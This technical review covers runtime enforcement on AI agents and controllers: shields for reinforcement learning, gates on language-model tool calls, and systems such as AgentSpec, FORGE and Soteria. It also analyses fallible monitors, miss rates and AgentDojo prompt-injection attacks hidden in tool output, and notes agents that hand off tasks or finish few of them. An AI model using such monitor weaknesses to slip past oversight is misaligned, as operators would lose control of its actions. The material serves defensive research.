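2. It sets every probability that is at most θ to 0.
3. It divides by the new total and draws an action from the result.

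Suppose that in cell 2 the controller chooses "stay" with probability 0.9 and "left" with probability 0.1, and the threshold is 0.05. After m visits without a "left", the weights are 0.9 for "stay" and 0.1 + γm for "left". The probability of "stay" after the first step is therefore

0.9 / (1 + γm)

It falls to the threshold when γm = 17. The table shows the final probability of "stay" for two values of γ.

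| Visits to cell 2 since the last "left" there | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 34 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 170 | 0 | 0 |

The shield rules out "stay" after 170 visits without a "left" if γ is 0.1, and after 34 if γ is 0.5. Once the robot moves left, the counter resets to 0 and the controller regains its original probabilities.

The robot will almost never reach these limits, because "left" becomes more likely with every visit. Without the shield, it would choose "stay" nine times on average before each "left", compared with about 3.1 times with the shield if γ is 0.1 and 1.8 times if γ is 0.5. The limits matter for sure enforcement, which has to hold on every run, however unlikely. Without a threshold, the probability of "stay" would shrink towards 0 but never reach it, so the robot could still stay forever.

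### What the shield guarantees, and at what cost

Anand and colleagues proved that a controller with a STAR always follows the template. A run that starts in the winning region therefore satisfies the policy, surely or almost surely depending on the template. The argument for co-live pairs is that after more than 1/γ uses, the weight is negative and the action is no longer available. For live groups, the other actions' share of the total weight keeps shrinking until it falls below the threshold. When a state belongs to only one live group, as in the corridor, this takes at most

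(1/θ − 1) / γ

visits, whatever the controller's own probabilities are. With a threshold of 0.05, that is 190 visits for γ = 0.1 and 38 for γ = 0.5. The method fails only if the controller gives all its probability to unsafe actions, because no weight is then left to distribute. The remedy is to add a small probability to every action beforehand.

Other theorems limit how much the shield interferes. For any length l and any tolerance ε, the operator can choose γ and θ small enough that the following holds. If a finite run of length l can still lead to a valid run, the shield lowers its probability by less than ε. Small values also protect what the controller learned:

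- If rewards count for less the later they come, the shield costs less than ε in expected reward, provided that every state lies in the winning region.
- If the controller maximises its average reward per step, the same holds for goals such as "visit the charger again and again", provided that the system can also get from any state to any other.

The condition on average reward weakens the result. Where it holds, a controller that gives every action some probability already reaches the charger infinitely often with probability 1, without any shield, by wandering. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such visits are extremely rare in practice and that the shield makes them frequent. But the theorem on average reward requires small values of γ and θ, which make visits rarer, so the operator has to decide whether average reward matters more than frequent visits.

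The shield makes a greater difference to a controller that always chooses "stay" in cell 2. That robot never charges without the shield but charges almost surely with it, because the shield makes it move left after at most 190 visits if γ is 0.1.

The operator can change γ while the robot is running, for example by raising it when the battery is low. The shield can also add new goals by combining their templates with the existing one, as long as the robot is then in a state from which it can meet all the goals. If a motor fails, the shield can mark the actions that need it as unsafe and adjust the template.

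Anand and colleagues tested STARs on 383 randomly generated grids, from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells. The robot's controller had learned to maximise its average reward without regard to the target cells. It then ran for 100,000 steps on each grid, once with a STAR and once with a naive method that only made its choices more random. At similar reward, the STAR produced far more visits to the target cells. Visits remained very infrequent with the naive method because the robot reached the targets only by accident. Raising γ increased visits but reduced reward, which fell faster on grids where the targets were far from the rewarding cells.

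Anand and colleagues compared their method only with the naive one, because the tools for the closest earlier methods were not accessible. In a further test, a STAR steered a simulated lunar lander towards its landing pad. The lander had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the pad. They provide recordings of this test but no success rates.

### Keeping a goal within reach

The shield in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) provides a weaker guarantee. It ensures that the controller can always achieve its goals, but it does not make the controller achieve them.

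Suppose a side room opens off cell 1 of the corridor, and its door locks behind the robot. The room is safe, so a safety shield lets the robot enter. Georgescu and colleagues' shield forbids entry, because the robot could never charge again. But their shield lets the robot wait in cell 2 forever, because the robot can still reach the charger from there.

The shield starts from a specification in GR(1) (generalised reactivity of rank 1), a fragment of temporal logic whose formulas have the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". Each side consists of a starting condition, rules for single steps and a list of conditions that must hold infinitely often. For the corridor, one assumption could be that the air is calm at infinitely many steps. The robot could then always reach its charger by moving left, and proving this would not require probability.

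An algorithm computes the winning region, which here contains the states from which some strategy can meet all the guarantees, including those that must hold infinitely often. This takes polynomial time for GR(1) but can take doubly exponential time for full temporal logic. The shield then blocks an action only if it would break a step rule or lead out of the winning region. Like a safety shield, it is a fixed list of permitted actions, so it cannot force progress.

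### Repairing a broken assumption

A shield's guarantee lapses when the environment breaks an assumption. Georgescu and colleagues detect this at run time and repair the specification. Their main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. Methane sometimes enters the mine, and pumping while it is present could cause an explosion. The original specification is:

- *Guarantee 1:* if the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
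- *Guarantee 2:* if there is methane, the pump is off at the next step.
- *Assumption 1:* after two consecutive steps of pumping, the water is no longer high.
- *Assumption 2:* high water and methane never occur together.

If high water and methane do occur together, the two guarantees contradict each other and the shield has no permitted action. The repair then proceeds as follows:

1. A checker detects the broken assumption, and the controller pauses.
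2. A learning program that infers logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. In the mine, it drops assumption 2.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees. If not, it returns a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation.
4. The learning program uses the counter-strategy to weaken the guarantees, and repeats this until the system can meet them. In the mine, guarantee 1 becomes "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump runs at the next step".
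5. The synthesis tool computes a new shield.

Georgescu and colleagues proved that the repaired specification is achievable and consistent with what has happened so far, and that the current state lies in the new winning region. They also proved that every run that met the old guarantees meets the new ones. The reverse is not always true, so the repaired shield may guarantee less than the original. Logic alone does not determine which guarantee to weaken. Weakening guarantee 2 would also have removed the contradiction, and the choice to weaken guarantee 1 instead rests on the judgement that an explosion is worse than a flood.

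The repair also begins only after the assumption has failed, when the old guarantees may no longer hold. Pausing the controller is easy in a simulation, but in a real mine the water would keep rising during the pause.

Goals without a deadline need their own assumptions. Georgescu and colleagues added the requirement that high water always clears eventually. No controller can guarantee this if methane may stay forever, so they also assumed that the mine is free of methane for two consecutive steps infinitely often. No checker can detect a violation of this assumption in a finite run, because the methane might still clear later. The checker can only warn the operator when methane has been present for an unusually long time.

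### Results on the mine pump and a video game

In the mine-pump experiment, controllers were trained for 200,000 steps in a simulation where assumption 2 held, then tested in one where it could fail. The reward is negative and penalizes electricity use at varying prices, switching the pump, and high water. "Success" is the share of test runs that met guarantee 2 and the weakened guarantee 1.

| Controller | Reward in the test | Success in the test |
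|---|---|---|
| fixed rules from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
| fixed rules from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| learned controller without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| learned controller with the original shield | −747 | 0% |
| learned controller with the repairing shield | −765 | 100% |

The original shield in the table passes the controller's action through whenever the guarantees contradict each other, which led to violations in the test. The repairing shield avoided these violations with almost the same reward. Operation was also much cheaper than with the fixed rules from the repaired specification, because a learned controller can pump early when electricity is cheap. Two standard methods that train a controller to respect constraints, without overriding its actions, succeeded throughout training but in only about 1% of test runs.

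The other experiment used the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The original specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step under water. In the test, it fell by two per step once it dropped to 48 of 64 units. Controllers with a shield for the original specification almost always ran out of oxygen. Those with the repairing shield never did, and they scored 58.8 on average, compared with 75.6 for controllers that had the repaired shield from the start. Scores in both of these groups varied widely between training runs.

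The repair kept the oxygen rule by removing the goals of rescuing divers at two of the four depths. The experiments do not measure whether the controllers achieved any goals of this kind. Success in *Seaquest* means only that the oxygen never ran out, and the two rules in the mine-pump test are also safety policies. The results therefore support the claim that repair preserves safety when an assumption fails, but they do not show that keeping a goal achievable leads a controller to achieve it.

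### What both methods need

Both methods need to know which states can follow each action. A STAR needs only this, not the probabilities, the rewards or the controller's inner workings. The GR(1) shield also needs a finite set of true-or-false variables that describe the world, and a way to read their values from the system's state. This suits oxygen levels and depths, but Georgescu and colleagues expect difficulties where the dynamics are continuous. Anand and colleagues faced the same issue when they applied STARs to the lunar lander, and had to divide its continuous states into a grid.

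The system must also start inside the winning region. Many robots can retrace their steps, so if they can reach a new goal from one safe position, they can usually reach it from every other. Neither method can help outside the winning region. If an adversary controls the gusts in the corridor, no cell lies in the winning region for charging, and the robot will not reach its charger whatever the value of γ.

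## Which policies can a gate on an AI agent's tool calls enforce?

A shield needs a model of which states can follow each action, and nobody has such a model for an agent that sends email, edits files and moves money. The agent is a language model with a set of tools, which are functions it can call by writing a name and arguments. The program that runs the agent reads this text, carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. A gate sits between the request and the tool, and must allow, block or replace each call before it takes effect. Shawn Ray's July 2026 preprint *What Can Be Enforced?* works out which policies such a gate can enforce.

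### The gate model

At each step the gate receives the history of calls that have taken effect, the proposed call, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as "does this email contain personal data?". Ray's theorem assumes that these answers are always correct. The gate then makes one of three decisions:

- *Allow:* the call takes effect as proposed.
- *Block:* nothing happens outside, and the agent may propose something else.
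- *Substitute:* a different call takes effect.

The gate resembles a suppression automaton more than a halting monitor, because the agent continues after a call is blocked. The gate also has no buffer. The history it checks does not include blocked calls, so it cannot release them later.

Ray's example is an assistant with three safety policies. It must never email personal data to a recipient not on an approved list, never transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day, and never send anything after the user revokes its access.

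Ray defines a gate as sound if the calls that take effect never form a finite run that no continuation can make obey the policy. A gate is transparent if, whenever the proposed run obeys the policy, the calls that have taken effect at every step are exactly those proposed so far. Precise enforcement has the same timing requirement.

### Why the gate stops at safety

Ray proved that a gate can enforce a satisfiable policy, soundly and transparently, if and only if

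1. the policy is a safety policy, and
2. the gate's state is enough to recognise which finite runs still have a valid continuation.

The state in this model consists of a control state from a finite set, a fixed number of registers that store values such as a recipient's name, and counters, some of which are kept separately for each recipient. If the gate may run any program, the second condition requires only an algorithm that, given the answers to the questions, recognises the repairable runs.

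If both conditions hold, the gate tracks the run and blocks exactly those calls that would leave no valid continuation. For the converse, suppose the policy is not a safety policy. Then some infinite run x is invalid although each of its finite beginnings has a valid continuation. Let the agent propose x, one call at a time. Each call leaves a valid continuation, so transparency requires the gate to allow it. The gate therefore lets all of x through, even though x is invalid.

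Random decisions do not help, because transparency requires the gate to allow each of these calls with probability 1. Replacing a call does not help either, because a different call would alter a run that may turn out to be valid, and an equivalent call would leave the same problem.

Ray uses the payment policy to show that gates can enforce strictly less than edit automata. When the agent proposes a pay, the gate must allow it because a confirm may follow, but the agent may then browse forever without confirming.

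This argument has a gap. Ray's definition of soundness rules out only finite runs that are beyond repair, and the payment policy has none, since a confirm can repair any finite run. Under this definition, a gate that allows every call is both sound and transparent for the payment policy, which contradicts the theorem. The proof has the same gap. It relies on x having a beginning beyond repair, but x was chosen because it has none. The theorem holds if soundness also requires every infinite run of calls that take effect to obey the policy, because the gate that lets x through is then unsound.

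### Irreversible calls and calls that cannot wait

A gate cannot enforce the payment policy because it must decide on each call before it sees the next one. An edit automaton can enforce the policy because it may wait before it outputs anything. Ray instead attributes the limit to the fact that payments are irreversible, but an edit automaton cannot retract its output either. Bauer and colleagues had already shown that if even an edit automaton must act on each step before it sees the next, it can enforce only safety policies when the target may stop at any point.

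Whether a call can be reversed does not determine whether it can wait. A bank transfer may be hard to reverse but easy to schedule for tomorrow, so if the agent does not need the result, the designer can choose whether to impose the timing demand. A web search has nothing to reverse, but the timing demand is unavoidable because the agent cannot continue without the results.

### Checking rules in advance

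A gate can apply a rule without knowing whether the rule can ever block anything, but the rule's author may want to check this beforehand, because a mistake could keep the rule from ever applying. Ray proved that no algorithm can do this check for all rules if they may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and compared with zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so an algorithm for the check could also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

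The question is decidable for a more limited class, which includes the daily spending cap. To enforce a cap c, the gate keeps one counter for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer of v if

spent + v ≤ c

These counters only go up, so an analysis can treat all values above the cap as the same. Recipients do not affect one another's limits, so the analysis needs to follow only one recipient on one day, however many the agent pays. The problem is then in PSPACE, meaning an algorithm can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rules. The date has to come from a clock the agent cannot influence.

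Rules in this class may compare a counter only with a fixed number. "Never refund a customer more than the customer has paid" is not in this class, because it compares two counters. Although both counters only go up, the difference between them can go up or down.

### Four systems for controlling agents

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches of a task. Four systems show what the rules look like in practice:

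- AgentSpec, from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, lets users attach responses to events.
- Agent-C, from Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, intervenes while the model is writing a call.
- FORGE, from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, checks what may have influenced a call.
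- Soteria, from He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, has the agent write a plan and verifies it before the agent acts.

| System | Form of the rules | When it intervenes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | trigger, conditions and response | before a call, after its result and when the agent finishes | caught over 90% of unsafe code; a household robot completed no hazardous tasks |
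| Agent-C | order of calls, with conditions on arguments, results and stored data | while the model writes a call | 100% compliance in customer-service tests |
| FORGE | Datalog, a logical query language | before a call | cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9% |
| Soteria | first-order logic over the whole run | before the first call, before each later call and at the end | no violations in 207 tasks with any of four models |

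A typical AgentSpec rule applies when the agent is about to transfer money, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and asks the user for approval if not. Rules can also stop the agent, have the model reconsider, or perform an action chosen in advance.

In the code test, the agent received 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories and tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless. In the household test, the robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

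One driving scenario goes beyond safety by requiring a car stuck behind a stationary vehicle to finish its journey. Wang and colleagues report full compliance in their driving tests, but the driving rules change the motion planner's settings, such as the distance at which the car overtakes, which can make arrival more likely but does not enforce it.

One of Agent-C's rules requires a shop's agent to identify the customer before it looks up an order, and to check that the order belongs to that customer. As the model writes a call, Agent-C uses a logic solver to test whether adding the call to the run would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model regenerate part or all of the call. In Ray's terms, this is a gate that substitutes calls.

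With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks that the agent completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. Kamath and colleagues require the run to satisfy the specification after every step, which limits Agent-C to safety policies. If a rule required one call to be followed later by another, the first call would break the rule immediately, so the gate would have to block it.

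FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an edge wherever one event may have influenced another. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file, but allows it if it depends only on public information.

The reduction in attacks was measured on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. In that test, FORGE was added to a prompt that repeats the user's request, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell substantially, from 83.7% to 62.5%. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee compliance only if every relevant call passes through the monitor and the graph records everything relevant to the policy.

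FORGE's rules can require an event, such as an approval, before a call, but not after it. Any gate that allows or blocks each call based only on what happened before it enforces a safety policy, because later events cannot make a forbidden call permissible.

In Soteria, a planner writes a plan as a graph of steps and conditions. A program verifier checks that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path through it obeys the rules. In an airline test, for example, the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not flown any part of it. The verifier rejects a plan that skips this check, and the planner tries again. A monitor also checks each tool call at run time, because the agent might depart from the plan.

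He and colleagues measured compliance against the same rules the monitor enforces, and corrected or added some rules while auditing the results. For safety rules, 100% compliance therefore follows largely from the design. The gain in completed tasks is less certain, because in five runs of the airline test with fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

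Soteria is the only one of the four with a tested rule that clearly goes beyond safety. The rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. It has the same form as the payment policy, with the write in place of the payment and the read in place of the confirmation. The monitor cannot prevent a violation when the agent proposes the write, because the agent may still read the file later. Soteria instead verifies that every path to the end of the plan includes the read, and checks for missing reads when the task ends.

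He and colleagues found no violations of this rule in 43 file and terminal tasks. But an agent that writes nothing cannot break the rule. With Gemini 3 Flash, Soteria's agent made 62 writes, compared with 281 for an agent without controls. Across the four models, Soteria's agents completed between 9% and 19% of these tasks.

### When a payment is still open

Ray's theorem leaves three ways to deal with such duties. The wrapper around the agent can delay the effects of calls, reverse them, or make sure that the duty is done before the agent finishes. Suppose the agent pays and never confirms. What the outside world sees depends on the method and on how the agent stops:

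| Method | The agent tries to finish | The agent crashes |
|---|---|---|
| hold the pay as a draft | nothing | nothing |
| refund the pay | pay; refund | pay; refund, if the wrapper detects the crash |
| refuse to let the agent finish | pay, then whatever the agent does next | pay |
| confirm on the agent's behalf when it tries to finish | pay; confirm | pay |

### Staging calls until the whole is valid

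For files, the wrapper can give the agent a working copy to write to and publish a file only after the agent has read it back. If the agent stops before reading it back, the original file is unchanged and nobody else sees the unchecked version. This is the buffering monitor again, with the working copy as its buffer.

A gate that can substitute calls can do the same for payments if the bank offers suitable tools. It replaces the pay call with one that creates a draft payment, and the confirm call with a single call that submits and confirms the draft. This does not satisfy Ray's step-by-step transparency, because the payment does not happen when the agent requests it. But a valid purchase still goes through, and an unfinished one has no effect.

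Staging requires a draft form of each tool. Like any buffer, it doesn't work for calls that need a real reply or cannot wait. The wrapper must also be able to release all the staged actions together. This is straightforward for files in one database, but flight and hotel bookings can rarely be made in a single transaction. If the flight is booked and the hotel is full, the wrapper has to cancel the flight.

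Holding a single call for approval is not enough. When AgentSpec prompts the user to approve a payment, the agent cannot make the confirm call until the user answers. Soteria's strict mode, which permits only the calls in the verified plan, also separates proposing a call from carrying it out, but handles one call at a time.

Soteria's verifier checks the agent's whole planned sequence of tool calls before any of them runs, so the tools don't need a way to hold their effects as drafts. In the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, the planner produced a fully verified plan 65 out of 68 times when it could reuse verified plans for standard procedures, and 38 out of 60 times when it couldn't. If the planner runs out of attempts, Soteria continues with a partly verified plan.

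Verifying a plan does not ensure that the agent follows it. With verified plans but no run-time monitor, GPT-5.4-mini complied with the rules in 80% of airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 58%. The monitor raised both rates to 100%, but it can do this only for safety rules.

In strict mode, the plan rules out many runs in advance. An earlier analysis did something similar for Bauer and colleagues' monitors, which let them precisely enforce more than safety policies. That result also depended on the target being unable to stop at the wrong moment. An agent, however, can lose its connection after a write and before the read that should follow. Soteria may itself cause such an interruption, because it aborts the task if a tool's result contradicts the tool's description.

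### Undoing and compensating

The wrapper can instead let each call take effect and repair the result if the agent does not complete its duty. An exact undo restores the earlier state, for example by replacing a file with a saved copy. This works only if nobody has acted on the change. Compensation adds a new action, such as a refund, that offsets the old one.

Refunding an unconfirmed payment does not enforce the original policy, which requires a confirm. The policy has to become "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm or a refund". The wrapper can then enforce it as an insertion automaton, by issuing the missing refund. It is better to do this at the end of the task than after a fixed timeout, since an agent that has finished will not confirm anything later.

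When calls depend on one another, the wrapper should usually undo them in reverse order, for example by cancelling an airport transfer before the flight it was meant to meet. A compensating call can also fail, for example if the refund period has expired. He and colleagues cite this kind of difficulty as a reason to verify plans in advance, because earlier calls may leave an agent in a state it cannot recover from.

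No later action can repair a leak. If an agent emails a secret file to an outsider, deleting the sent message does not erase what the outsider has learned. Rules like FORGE's therefore need a gate that acts before the call, even where the wrapper can reverse payments and file changes.

### Refusing to let the agent finish

Most agents signal when they consider a task complete. If the gate treats this signal as another call, it can block the signal while a payment is unconfirmed. The rule "never finish with an unconfirmed pay" is a safety policy because the violation happens when the agent finishes, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A gate can therefore enforce the rule within the limits of Ray's theorem.

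But this rule is weaker than the payment policy. It permits an agent to pay and then browse forever, or to crash, because the agent doesn't finish in either case. Real agents also have limits on time and money. In He and colleagues' tests, each task ended after at most 100 steps, whether or not the agent had done everything required.

Blocking an agent from finishing gives it another chance to confirm but does not force it to. Soteria's strict mode prompts the model to continue if it stops before the end of the plan, but the model may still do something else. An agent whose calls are blocked may also fail to do useful work. Dantas and colleagues describe a customer-service study in which monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They give this finding, which comes from a single study, the lowest certainty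 rating.

A clear plan can lead a capable model to take a required action. In the retail test without controls, Claude Opus 4.6 made the required change to an order in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. In 23 tasks, it handed the customer over to a human instead. With Soteria's plans, it made the required kind of change every time. This result is limited to that model and those tasks, and would not cover an agent that ignored the plan.

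For a guarantee that does not depend on the agent's cooperation, the wrapper has to perform the duty itself. AgentSpec provides the means, because a rule can respond to the finish signal with an action of its own. A rule for the payment policy could look like this:

```
rule @confirm_open_payment
trigger agent_finish
check payment_is_open
enforce invoke_action(confirm)
end
```

When the agent tries to finish with an open payment, the wrapper issues the confirm call and the agent continues. The next time the agent tries to finish, no payment is open, so the rule does not apply. This wrapper is the insertion automaton with a stop signal, and it also needs the authority to confirm payments.

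Some duties lose their purpose when the wrapper performs them instead of the agent. For example, the wrapper can read a file back after the agent writes it, and the run will then satisfy Soteria's rule. But the agent was supposed to read the file to notice mistakes, and it can't do that if the wrapper discards the contents.

If the agent crashes, the finish signal never arrives. To handle crashes, the wrapper has to run separately from the agent and act on its own before a deadline, like Hublet and colleagues' proactive monitors.

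## How much of the guarantee survives when the monitor can be wrong and the agent reacts?

The theorems assume that the monitor identifies each action correctly. This is easy when a program calls a function named "pay", but harder when a classifier has to infer from the wording of an email whether a customer has confirmed a purchase. If the buffering monitor for the payment policy relies on such a classifier, it can make four kinds of error.

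| Error | What the monitor does | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| It reads a confirm as a browse | keeps the pay, and everything after it, in the buffer | transparency, until it recognises a later confirm |
| It reads a browse as a confirm | releases the pay | soundness, unless a real confirm gets out later |
| It reads a pay as a browse | lets the pay through if the buffer is empty | soundness, unless a real confirm gets out later |
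| It reads a browse as a pay | starts to hold harmless actions | transparency, until it recognises a confirm |

A cautious operator therefore needs a classifier that is slow to recognise a confirm and quick to recognise a pay.

A missed confirm can also cause harm through the agent's reaction. The monitor has already returned a success response for the purchase, so the agent reports success. If the customer complains that nothing has arrived, the agent may buy again. When the monitor detects the second confirm, it releases both purchases, which satisfies the policy but charges the customer twice.

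### How errors add up

Suppose a gate misses each violation with probability β, independently of the others. Over H violating steps, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − β)^H

If the gate misses 1% of violations and the agent attempts 50, the chance that at least one gets through is about 39%. If only five of those 50 steps are violations, the chance falls to about 5%. Both figures assume that misses are independent. Without that assumption, the chance over 50 violations ranges from 1%, if the misses always occur together, to 50%, if they never coincide.

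The same arithmetic applies to a payment held in a buffer. If the monitor mistakes 1% of browses for a confirm, and its errors are independent, it has a 39% chance of releasing an unconfirmed pay within 50 browses. On the endless run "pay, then browse forever", it releases the pay with probability 1. Any fixed rate of independent errors above zero has this effect, so the buffering monitor loses its guarantee for infinite runs.

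### Misses and false blocks

Many judges return a score instead of a yes or no, and the gate blocks a call when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but blocks more calls that obey the policy. *What Can Be Enforced?* uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to find the best trade-off. For a given miss rate, the rule with the fewest false blocks divides the likelihood of the available evidence under a violation by its likelihood under compliance, and blocks the call when this ratio is high enough. No combination of judges can do better with the same information.

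One of Ray's synthetic judges gives normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for compliant calls and 2.5 for violations. The best trade-off for this judge is as follows.

| Violations missed | Compliant calls blocked | Chance of a miss in 50 independent violations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 99% |
| 5% | 20% | 92% |
| 1% | 43% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 72% | 5% |

A gate that looks acceptable on a single call can therefore be either unsafe or nearly useless over a long task.

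Giving the monitor more information can improve the trade-off. Ray built 123 pairs of cases in which the tool calls were identical and only the source of the instruction differed: either the user or untrusted tool output. A judge that sees only the call cannot do better than chance at telling which one was authorised. When the context was included, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in almost every pair, but the 3-billion version gave both calls the same score in 108 pairs.

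### A certificate from labelled examples

An operator rarely knows the distribution of a judge's scores. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from examples instead, without assuming any particular distribution. Let δ be the acceptable risk that an episode contains a missed violation, and let H be the number of steps. The operator then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect n examples of violations and have the judge score them.
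2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k = ⌊(n + 1)δ/H⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Use the kth lowest score as the threshold. If k is 0, block everything.

Suppose a new violation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The gate misses it only if it ranks among the lowest k, which has probability at most k/(n + 1) ≤ δ/H. Summing over H steps, the probability of missing any violation is at most δ.

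The steps need not be independent, but the certificate requires new violations to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning their order carries no information. An attacker who changes tactics after calibration breaks this condition. The bound is also an average over possible calibration sets and episodes, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a gate whose risk exceeds the bound.

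The method needs many examples of violations, because k reaches 1 only if n is at least H/δ − 1. With a 5% risk target, that means 19 violations for one step and 999 for a 50-step episode. Calibrating on whole episodes removes the factor H but requires the recorded episodes to be exchangeable with future ones.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, 35 of which were attacks. Each calibration used half the data, which left too few violations for a 5% risk target, so every judge's calibrated threshold blocked everything. At a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions.

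These figures vary with the test. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge with a 10% target blocked only 3% of compliant calls. The AgentDojo test also used only instructions, whereas a deployed gate could examine the tool calls and conversation too.

### A shield that misreads the state

Ray contrasts fallible judges with shields, which assume that the state can be checked exactly. This assumption fails if the corridor robot's position sensor can be off by one cell. Suppose the robot is in cell 3 but the sensor reports cell 2. The shield permits "stay", and a gust then pushes the robot down the stairs.

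If the error never exceeds one cell, the shield can stay safe by allowing only actions that are safe in every cell consistent with the reading.

| Reading | Safe cells the robot may be in | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | left, stay, right |
| 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | left, stay |
| 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | left |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | left |
| 4 | 3 | left |

For every sensor reading, the shield can permit at least one action that is safe in all the cells the robot might occupy, so the safety guarantee still holds in full. However, the robot can deliberately move right only when the sensor reports cell 0. If the sensor can report any cell at any time, the shield has to permit only "left". In other systems, the possible states may have no safe action in common, and this approach then fails.

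The same small error can cause the robot to violate the charging policy. Suppose the sensor always reports cell 0 when the robot is in cell 1, and the controller chooses "stay" whenever it reads 0. A STAR that counts visits by sensor reading would keep recording visits to the charger. The robot would remain safe but never reach the charger.

### Why records of an unmonitored agent are not enough

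Counting the calls a gate would have blocked in old records is not enough to evaluate it, because blocking a call changes what the agent does next, and the records do not contain that reaction.

Ray proves the point with two systems that each take two steps. In both, the first call is a violation half the time, to take one case, and the judge gives every call the same score. If the gate allows the first call, the second is always harmless. The systems differ only after a block:

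- In system A, the second call is still always harmless.
- In system B, the second call is a violation half the time.

Without a gate, the two systems produce identical records. A gate that must prevent every violation has to block the first call in both, because the score is uninformative. In system A, it can then allow the second call, so it blocks half a compliant call per episode on average. In system B, it must block both calls, and the average rises to one. The operator cannot tell from records collected without the gate which average to expect.

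The gate can block fewer compliant calls if it keeps a record of what it blocked. In another two-step model, a blocked call with a high score often leads to a second violation, while a blocked call with a low score rarely does. The judge gives the second call the same score in both cases. With the risk limited to 5%, the best gate with a full memory blocks an average of 0.551 compliant calls per episode. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.863, and the best fixed threshold blocks 1.137. Computing these figures requires a known model of how the agent reacts, which operators of real agents do not have.

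Ray therefore also ran an agent, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with the gate in place. The judges were the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The tasks and the hidden malicious instructions came from AgentDojo. Each row of the table covers 949 episodes.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45 | 25.4% | 0% |
| 7-billion judge, higher threshold | 30 | 24.3% | 12% |
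| 3-billion judge, lower threshold | 4 | 18.0% | 78% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The reduction with the 7-billion-parameter judge was not statistically significant across the test groups. Because the two judges used different thresholds, the results do not show that the smaller model is the better judge.

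A second run matched each gated episode with an ungated one. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. Ray attributes the 5 to the agent's reaction, since a blocked call can change what the agent does next. Some of the 5 may be due to chance, because the number of successful attacks on the ungated agent also varied between runs, from 45 in the first to 38 in the second on the same three groups of tasks.

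Performance on fixed examples was also a poor guide. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in the earlier test, blocked up to 35% of calls in the banking tasks but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144. All these models are small, and Ray notes that a leading model would complete more tasks but also be easier to attack in this way.

### When a gate helps the agent finish

Blocking calls can raise task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports that four simple gates did so for an agent serving simulated airline customers. The agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, including those the airline's rules forbade. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

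The gates were ordinary code that compared each proposed change with the database. One stopped the agent from cancelling bookings that did not qualify for cancellation. When a gate blocked a call, it returned the reason to the agent. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a repetition with three times as many trials. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

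Deterministic code can still be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared the blocked calls with reference solutions. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. This comparison measures false blocks, not violations that the gates missed. The gates also let a call through if their own code crashed, which favors task success over soundness.

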